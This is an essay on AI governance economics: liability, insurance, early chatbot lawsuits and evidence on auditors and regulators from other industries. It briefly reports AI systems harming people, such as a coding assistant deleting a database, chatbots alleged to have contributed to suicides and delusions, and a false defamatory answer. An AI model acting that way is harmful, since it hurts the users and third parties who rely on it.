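Contracts can assign a risk to whoever is best able to reduce it. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants, and pay any damages, if a copyright owner sued them over what the assistants produced. Developers also use contracts to shift risk away from themselves. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, so the cap for somebody who pays $20 a month is $240. Courts do not always enforce such caps, particularly when somebody has been injured.

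Polinsky and Shavell offer only limited support to critics of AI institutes. Their doubts about lawsuits apply where both markets and regulation are strong, and their main examples, drugs and cars, are among the most heavily regulated products. They also mention that in an ideal world the government might give consumers more information about product risks, which is close to what a public tester does. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because those victims are not its customers and cannot punish it by buying elsewhere.

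### Courts or regulators

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) gives the standard account of when courts control risk better than regulators. Which works better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

A developer usually knows more than officials do about how its model works and what a precaution would cost. This favours liability, especially strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Shavell's 2005 survey *Liability for Accidents* points out that a court applying this rule needs to measure only the harm. Most accidents instead fall under the negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if he took less than reasonable care, so the court must also work out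 what reasonable care would have been. But governments know more than developers about some dangers, such as which laboratory techniques matter most for a biological weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret.

The largest technology companies could survive a very large court judgment, but a start-up or a research group that gives its model away could not. Lawsuits are also often unlikely, because the victim of a fraudulent email can seldom tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whose model it was.

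Courts are generally cheaper to run than regulators, because a court costs money only after somebody has been harmed, while a regulator has to be paid every year. But Shavell had in mind larger bodies than a testing office with a regular budget of $10 million, and a single big lawsuit can cost that much.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment also call for direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak when injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

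Shavell compared liability with regulation, and an AI institute without legal powers is neither. It could supply evidence to courts as well as to a regulator. So even if critics are right that courts would govern AI better than a regulator, that is not by itself an argument against funding the institute.

### A precaution worth 50 million dollars

Suppose a precaution costs 30 million dollars and would cut the chance of a 100-billion-dollar harm by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction saves society 50 million dollars in expectation, so a developer ought to take the precaution. Whether the developer does so under strict liability depends on how much of the saving it receives.

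| The developer's position | Its expected saving | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full $100 billion | $50 million | Takes the precaution |
| It can pay only $2 billion | $1 million | Declines |
| It can pay in full, but courts hold it liable in only 30% of cases | $15 million | Declines |
| It can pay in full, but another firm pays half the damages | $25 million | Declines |

The firm with 2 billion dollars is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such an injurer treats any liability above its assets as if it equaled them. Someone with 30,000 dollars is no more afraid of a 100,000-dollar judgment than of a 30,000-dollar one. In the AI example, the precaution pays for itself only if the developer has at least 60 billion dollars in assets.

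Courts can in principle make up for victims who never sue or cannot prove their case. If they hold injurers liable in only 30% of cases, they can multiply damages by 1/0.3, as Shavell suggests. Damages would then be 333 billion dollars, and the threat of paying them would work only on a developer that has at least 200 billion.

A developer and a company that builds a product on its model could easily end up sharing the damages. But they have a contract and can agree on who will take the precaution. According to Shavell, injurers who act together take the right amount of care.

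The negligence rule strengthens the critics' case because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, even if the harm still happens. Taking the precaution therefore removes the firm's whole expected bill. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of harm from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent. A solvent firm that expects to be held liable in 30% of cases would face an average bill of 45 million dollars without the precaution, so it would rather spend the 30 million on it. If courts always held careless firms liable, a firm would need assets of only 20 billion dollars to make the same choice. The firm with 2 billion would still not take the precaution, since its expected bill is at most 3 million.

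Negligence has its own weaknesses. The court has to know whether a given precaution was reasonable, and the rule does little to limit how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Once a developer has met the standard of care, the rule gives it no further reason to consider how many people it gives the model to.

Insurance could give the small firm a reason to take the precaution, but only if the state made it compulsory. Without the precaution, a full policy at a fair price would cost 150 million dollars, and 98 per cent of that would cover losses the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law required the policy and the insurer could check for the precaution, taking it would lower the premium to 100 million. The firm would then save 50 million in premiums by spending 30 million on the precaution. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, and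 the firm would be even less careful than it was without insurance because it would no longer be risking its own 2 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, derives this result generally. He adds that such requirements can keep out firms with few assets even when their work would be worthwhile. That would benefit the established companies that R Street suspects of wanting barriers to entry.

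### Four kinds of harm

Markets deal best with defects that hurt a customer. If a coding assistant deletes a company's database, its developer will lose that company's business, and a large customer can insist on a contract that provides for compensation. Developers can also come under pressure when a defect hurts their customers' customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. An airline that has to pay for such mistakes will examine the next chatbot it buys more carefully. Consumers are in a weaker position. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every night has not tested it and cannot negotiate its terms, so if it harms him, his family depends on the courts.

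Neither prices nor contracts account for the harm to third parties when someone misuses an AI model. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers would have been in this position if the company's attacker had used one. Whether such victims should be able to sue the model's developer is the most disputed question in this area.

A developer has reason to prevent the theft of a model that may have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But it will spend no more on protection than the theft would cost it. If a theft would lose the developer 500 million dollars of business and do 5 billion dollars of damage to other people, the developer has reason to spend as though the total loss were 500 million. A court is unlikely to make it pay for all of the 5 billion, because judges hesitate to hold a company responsible for what a thief does with its property.

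Courts do worst with diffuse harm. Shoppers who each lose 2 dollars to fake AI-written product reviews have little reason to hire a lawyer, just as Olson's scattered users have little reason to lobby. Shavell describes an injurer who could prevent all the harm by spending a hundredth of its value on care, but who takes no care because suing would cost each victim more than he lost. Class actions sometimes solve this problem. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book, to settle a class action claiming that it had downloaded pirated copies of hundreds of thousands of books. That case was unusually easy to organize because copyright law provides fixed damages and a register of owners, neither of which is available to shoppers misled by fake reviews.

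### Criminals and toolmakers

If alignment is easy, models will reliably do what their users want, which makes them better tools for criminals. But they will also do what their developers want, so a developer who decides that its model should refuse to write ransomware has a good chance of getting it to refuse. This makes misuse easier to prevent, but the developer still gains little from preventing it, because the people a hacker would attack are not party to the sale of the model. Refusals also annoy honest customers, since security engineers ask many of the same questions as hackers, and a rival whose model refuses less may win their business.

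The critics reply that criminals, rather than the makers of the tools they use, should be liable for crimes. In the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye observes that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster uses the phone. American courts have mostly taken this view of toolmakers. Suits against gun manufacturers over shootings generally failed, and in 2005 Congress protected the industry from most of them. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing also lost their suit against a fertilizer manufacturer over the material in the bomb.

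Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, give this reply an economic basis. If users can pay for the harm they do, the law should hold only them liable, because they will then be careful and demand safe products. Holding the manufacturer liable can make things worse. In their example, a product costs 10 dollars to make, and 99 per cent of buyers are harmless and value it at 12.99. The other 1 per cent each cause 300 dollars of harm and value it at 310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge everybody 13 dollars, so the harmless buyers leave, the price rises to 310 dollars, and only the harmful buyers remain. An AI developer that had to pay for every crime its users committed might similarly raise prices for millions of students and office workers.

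But the same paper shows that the critics' rule fails when users cannot pay for the harm they cause. Insolvent users want cheap products without safety features and use them carelessly. If all users are alike, the best rule makes the user pay what he can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Prison can deter people who have no money, although Hay and Spier consider criminal penalties costly and often ineffective. Such penalties are even less effective against a hacker in a country that will not extradite him.

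An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can also watch for illicit requests and close accounts, whereas a fertilizer manufacturer has no control over what a farmer does with fertilizer after selling it. That makes the developer more like an employer, whom the law often holds responsible for accidents employees cause because the employer can control the employees and has money to pay. A telephone company can also cut off a customer who uses its lines for fraud, but it does not help write the customer's script, as an AI model can.

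This argument is weaker for developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to run. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor use and that others can remove the safeguards, often at little cost. Developers' only real chance to prevent misuse is before release. Although he is wary of central regulators, Ball also rejects the idea that governments can deal with advanced AI simply by policing how people use it.

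A liability rule between the two extremes would make a developer pay only if its safeguards were unreasonably weak. This would spare the students and office workers in Hay and Spier's example most of the price rise, but someone would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

### The first lawsuits

The best-known early cases concern harm to users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and allowed her to treat the app as a product with a defective design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms.

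The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI argued, among other defences, that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Because she was a stranger to the product in Polinsky and Shavell's sense, her case tests more directly whether courts can address harm that market forces do not prevent.

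In an earlier case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters had suffered no loss. She also found no negligence, because OpenAI had presented expert evidence about its efforts to reduce false answers and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently.

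These cases give the critics some support. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies acted before any verdict. But questions from legislators and the Federal Trade Commission also put pressure on them. And other developers can learn very little about what they should do from a settlement on secret terms. The settlement came almost two years after Garcia's son died, and no court had by then decided whether the design was defective.

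Legislators have proposed both more liability and less. A US Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would, like Ball's certification scheme, protect developers from some lawsuits. The protection would apply when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information. In September 2025, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. The European Union has already adopted product liability rules that apply strict liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

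A safe harbour from liability makes most sense when an activity is very beneficial and the threat of paying damages would discourage it too much, as many people believe is true of vaccines. But if a developer can qualify by publishing a document that nobody checks, the people it harms lose the right to sue and get no extra safety in return.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been reluctant to take on the role critics give them. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

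An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford to pay $400 million for one company's AI mistake, but not for a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurance works by spreading risks that seldom come true together, but many businesses rely on the same few models. Better measurement would let an insurer estimate how likely such a fault was, but the losses would be just as connected.

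Other insurers do sell coverage for AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay out when a system performs worse than in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, audits AI agents against a standard it wrote and then insures them. Both start-ups do the checking that Shavell's favourable case for insurance depends on. But they mostly cover companies that use AI, and the losses they cover are far smaller than a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe.

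### Who sets the standard of care

Critics of public testing can point to these start-ups as evidence that insurers, who pay for their own misjudgments, will fund good measurements without government help. Courts have also set standards of care for new technologies for centuries. Unlike Britain's AISI or America's CAISI, a judge can order a developer to hand over internal documents and make its engineers testify under oath. A few such cases might reveal more about safety practices than years of voluntary testing. On this view, an official standard could even do harm, because developers would aim to pass its tests and courts might excuse those that passed.

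Strict liability would let courts avoid the question of reasonable care. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which is a technical question in many misuse cases. A hacker who used a chatbot, for example, might have managed just as well with a search engine. Finding out requires comparing what people can do with and without the model. The early AI institutes were set up partly to study such questions.

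The argument for public measurement is stronger when the harm is rare and very large. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but no insurer has a claims history for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and a court can examine such an attack only after it has happened. Tests are the main evidence available beforehand. Some of the most important tests use secret information about weapons, which a private insurer may be unable to obtain and a judge may be unable to discuss in public.

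Tests are also expensive to run, but their results are cheap to share. An insurer that publishes its results gives them to its competitors, so it has a good reason to keep them private. It can then set its own premiums well, but the courts, other insurers and smaller customers learn nothing. This is an ordinary argument for public funding, and it holds even if every AI system is perfectly obedient. The government could pay private laboratories to run the tests and publish the results, rather than run the tests itself.

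Uncertainty about the standard of care harms developers as well as victims. Shavell reports that when courts make mistakes about negligence, firms may take too much care to avoid a wrong verdict. An AI company might withhold a useful medical feature for this reason. A public benchmark could reassure a careful company, although a poor benchmark would mislead every court that relied on it. In the Walters case, the judge had OpenAI's account of its precautions and nothing from Walters to compare it with. Walters could have hired an expert, as litigants usually do, but an expert can say more about reasonable care when someone has measured how often competing models make the same mistake.

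## Experiments and statistical studies from other industries

Factories, machine tools and medicines have no aims of their own, so research on how to check them covers only cases where the easy-alignment condition holds. Economists have studied hundreds of companies at once, sometimes choosing at random which ones an outsider would check, and then counted the injuries or measured the pollution. Three years of AI testing cannot provide this kind of evidence. Each study tests only one or two steps of the critics' argument.

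### Who pays the auditor

The most informative experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a system under which highly polluting plants hired private auditors, who measured emissions on three visits a year and reported to the state pollution board. The formal rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) on average, less than the required measurements cost, so auditors were presumably skipping some of them.

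Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched the repeat measurements.

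The researchers also sent engineers to plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7 per cent of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29 per cent of readings, and the new arrangements cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

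Plants with honest auditors then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the pollution board punished violations. The board seldom did much about small ones, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of 7,300 dollars per plant and costs of 1,300 dollars.

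The Gujarat experiment counts against the claim that a state institute adds little to the evaluators whom developers hire. Gujarat had dozens of competing audit firms, and competition led them to supply the reports their customers wanted. But the experiment does not show that auditors should work for the state, because private firms did the audits in both groups. It also does not show which part of the package mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

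Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. They suggest that reputation may work better where a few large auditors dominate a market, as they do in finance. That would support R Street's argument that a careless evaluator loses its customers. But the researchers add that, in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without public oversight.

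Credit ratings provide a narrower test of whether it matters who pays. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two private agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The study was not randomized, but both agencies were private, so public ownership cannot explain the difference.

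Critics of state testing could cite a second experiment that the Gujarat team ran at the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) doubled the rate at which the pollution board's own staff inspected some plants, and found that compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned to plants at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors had planned themselves. In this one state, changing private auditors' incentives achieved much more than sending more public inspectors. That reform still needed somebody to assign the auditors, pay them and check their work, and a public board to act on what they found.

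### Public inspectors and workplace injuries

California's workplace safety agency used to pick some of its inspections at random from lists of businesses in dangerous industries, including woodworking and metalworking (Claims Journal, 2012). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

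HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs* reports that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and that the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his co-authors had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival. A sample of this size could still miss a small loss of jobs, and it left out companies with several sites, which may have their own safety departments.

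The result bears on the claim that markets and liability are enough. Californian employers already had to carry insurance that paid injured workers regardless of fault. This is close to the strict liability with compulsory cover that Shavell's theory recommends when an injurer might be unable to pay. Public inspection still prevented injuries that insurance had not. A defender of liability could point out that insurers adjust a small company's premium only partly to its own record of claims, so these employers did not bear the full cost of their accidents. Most small AI developers probably would not bear the full cost of theirs either.

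A larger study of the federal safety agency, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found much the same effect. It examined a programme that allocated some inspections at random, and estimated that each one prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose workplaces. The programme covered only workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so inspections of ordinary offices would prevent far fewer injuries (Arnold Ventures, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*).

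Both studies measure the effect of an inspection, not of having an inspection agency. The uninspected businesses were subject to the same laws and knew that an inspector might come, so the results leave out any care they took for that reason. The inspectors could also impose fines, whereas an AI institute can only help companies learn. Neither study can separate the effect of what employers learned from an inspection from the effect of what they feared.

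### An industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. American manufacturers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) dates to 1989. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow common codes on pollution, accident prevention and similar matters, but the programme initially had no means of enforcing them.

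King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used about a decade of the emissions data that American plants must report to the government, covering more than 3,000 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said he was sceptical of industry self-regulation generally, while a spokeswoman for one member, Georgia-Pacific, defended the programme's goals.

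The likely reason is the one Olson gave for the failure of large groups. A company that ignored the codes kept its membership and shared the better reputation the others were paying for. Critics of AI institutes who rely on public choice theory should expect the same free riding in a voluntary agreement among developers. A group of five or six companies might do better than one of more than a hundred, because each can see what the others are doing and has more to lose if the agreement fails.

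Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members is less reliable than an experiment. Heavy polluters were more likely to join, and perhaps they would have improved slowly anyway. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this statistically and still found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

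The theory of externalities predicts both results, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. For AI, this suggests that an industry code could do a lot to prevent errors that lose a developer its customers, but much less to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

Responsible Care later added compulsory compliance and audits, according to Basta in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. The findings on pollution are therefore evidence against voluntary codes without penalties, like the original programme, but provide little evidence about a stricter private scheme.

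### Two supervisors for the same bank

The claim that public bodies come to favour the firms they oversee is harder to test, because nobody can observe how a stricter official would have treated the same firm. American banking rules allow a comparison, because state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law requires the two to alternate in examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule. Each examination ends with a score for the bank's soundness.

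*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's score almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by raising scores more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits when a federal examiner was in charge, so some were evidently more candid with a stricter examiner. In states with more lenient supervisors, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

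In their 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry explained some of the differences between states. In the version published in 2014, they instead attributed the leniency to the greater weight that state officials gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to those officials' smaller resources. They found no support for self-interest as the explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank. State supervisors objected that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison.

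This study shows that two public bodies can apply identical rules very differently, but not whether public supervision is better than none, since both supervisors are public. A government that wants strict testing should therefore worry about an institute whose ministry is also responsible for attracting AI investment, even if no company lobbies the staff. Resources also played a part in the study, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit capture by keeping an institute underfunded.

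### Testers who later join the industry

Better evidence of capture comes from the US patent office. A patent examiner decides more or less alone whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law graduate can start at such a firm on as much as $160,000.

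Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each speciality almost at random, so an examiner could not easily choose the strongest applications from a firm he liked. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8.5 to 12 percentage points on a grant rate of roughly two-thirds.

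This estimate rests on few decisions, since the sample shrinks by only about 170 applications when Tabakovic and Wollmann leave out the eventual employers for their next test. Their other tests use many more applications, and their results are consistent with the first. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work. They favoured firms near the universities they had attended, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Those who left favoured their future employers more in years when private companies were hiring.

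The favoured patents were also weaker. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often than others, which suggests that the examiners had granted patents they would otherwise have refused or narrowed. Yet on their other patents, the examiners who eventually left for law firms seem to have done better work than their colleagues, since those patents generally attracted 6 to 9 per cent more citations. The office might lose its best people if such moves were banned, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone do not justify a ban.

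*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had, if anything, been tougher in court than those who did not. The researchers suggest that government lawyers show law firms their ability by winning hard cases. But they also found signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC.

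The difference probably comes from what impresses a future employer. A law firm that files patents gains from a generous examiner and little from a strict one, while a firm that defends companies in court wants a lawyer who wins. An AI tester is in some ways closer to the SEC lawyer, because finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed takes the same skills that the developer's own safety team needs.

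Any bias would be harder to detect among AI testers than among patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's treatment of one law firm with her treatment of hundreds of others. Only about half a dozen companies build the most advanced AI models, and a public tester could plausibly work for any of them. If that prospect made her lenient, she would be lenient towards all of them, so comparing her treatment of different companies would not reveal the bias.

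Private testers have the same temptation. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies of credit-rating analysts, who gave higher ratings to companies that later employed them. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in one study. Moving the tests from a government institute to a private evaluator would therefore not remove the problem, although a private evaluator that paid more might lose fewer staff.

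### When checking delays a product

The critics' best evidence that public testing can do more harm than good comes from medicines. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a new drug effective as well as safe. The law also ended a rule that had let a company sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object in time.

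Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated the cost of this law. Companies introduced around 40 new drugs a year in the decade before it and about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law accounted for the whole decline. Patients gained a little by wasting less money on useless drugs, but lost much more because good drugs never appeared or became more expensive. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on medicines.

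Later economists accepted that the law had reduced innovation but doubted that it explained all of the decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than American law was also making new drugs harder to find. Their results still imply that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

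Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is more doubtful. He reasoned that ineffective drugs did little economic damage because doctors and patients soon abandoned them. But when the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had come onto the market before 1962, it eventually judged 1,051 ineffective, and many of these had been on sale for years. His count of new drugs also gave a slight variation on an existing medicine the same weight as a cure.

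Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that regulation had burdened American drug companies very unevenly. Research at small companies became much less productive, while the largest companies lost little and gained sales as competition weakened. Critics expect the same pattern from a compulsory test for AI models.

In 1992, Congress tried to reduce the delays. Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about five times as high if the FDA had approved it in those two months. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and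 the researchers made corrections but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and three other colleagues, 2012), which also counted severe warnings, found a similar pattern. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern.

The benefits of faster reviews can outweigh the harm from mistakes. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved well over 100,000 years of life. They estimated that the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was no more than about 56,000 years, even on pessimistic assumptions. By these estimates, the FDA was too slow before 1992, as Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict.

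The fees are consistent with the findings from Gujarat, where the companies being checked also supplied the money. Like a plant under the new audit system, a drug company cannot choose its reviewer, and it pays the same fee whatever the verdict. The industry still has some influence over the agency as a whole, because Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with the companies.

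The costs that Peltzman measured do not arise when an institute can test a model but cannot delay or block its release. They would matter under the American AI Security Act, whose exception for missed government deadlines resembles the rule that Congress abolished for drugs in 1962. The exception protects developers from endless delay, but it would also put reviewers under the kind of deadline pressure that Carpenter and his colleagues studied, and they would have much less time for each model than the FDA has for each drug.

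### From factories to AI models

These bodies mostly inspect things that change slowly and cause measurable harm. The limit for suspended particles in Gujarat stayed the same throughout the experiment, and engineers could repeat a measurement ten days later because a boiler emits much the same smoke from week to week. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. However, AI tests are easier to repeat exactly if the developer keeps a copy of the model, because a second team can test the same system, whereas engineers cannot retest smoke that a boiler emitted a week earlier.

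Sample size is a greater obstacle. Levine and colleagues needed more than 800 workplaces to detect a 9 per cent fall in injuries. There are few leading AI developers, and catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so no comparable study could show whether an AI institute prevents harm. Researchers could still study intermediate results, such as whether developers fix the faults that public testers report, or whether hired evaluators miss faults that others find.

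In nearly all of these studies, someone also had the legal power to act on the findings. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the board could cut off their electricity. Evidence on information alone is weaker. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) attributed the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures, and found no effect of the grades after accounting for it. An institute that can only publish therefore should not expect the results that inspectors with penalties achieved, although banks and software companies may read test reports more carefully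 than diners read hygiene grades.

No study here compares public and private testers with the same pay, independence and access, so these studies cannot settle whether the state should employ the testers. The evidence on how auditors are paid is much stronger. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor is unreliable unless someone checks the work. Private auditors can be fairly honest when their income does not depend on pleasing the company. A government could apply this to AI by assigning private evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund, without running its own laboratory.

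Someone would still need to be able to tell whether the evaluators were doing their work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked by measuring the same smoke and water again. Whoever did this for AI would need staff, computers and access to the models, but only enough to repeat a sample of the tests.

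## Case histories from other technical regulators

An official inquiry can read an agency's files and question its staff, so it can explain how a failure happened in a way that a comparison of 800 workplaces cannot. But it reveals little about how common such failures are. People remember an aircraft crash, but no commission investigates a design fault that an inspector caught in time, so the famous cases make regulators look worse than they are. Case histories of self-governance have the same bias, except where scholars chose an industry body because it succeeded. Famous cases are still useful for finding out what made an abuse possible and what ended it.

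### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate aircraft certification work to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees approves documents and test results on the FAA's behalf. Most countries' aviation authorities delegate too, because manufacturers have expertise that would be expensive to duplicate.

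In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that dated from 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On the Indonesian flight a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up.

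The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains what the FAA did not know. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall, but did not add the change to the certification plans. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed, and received it much too late to influence the design.

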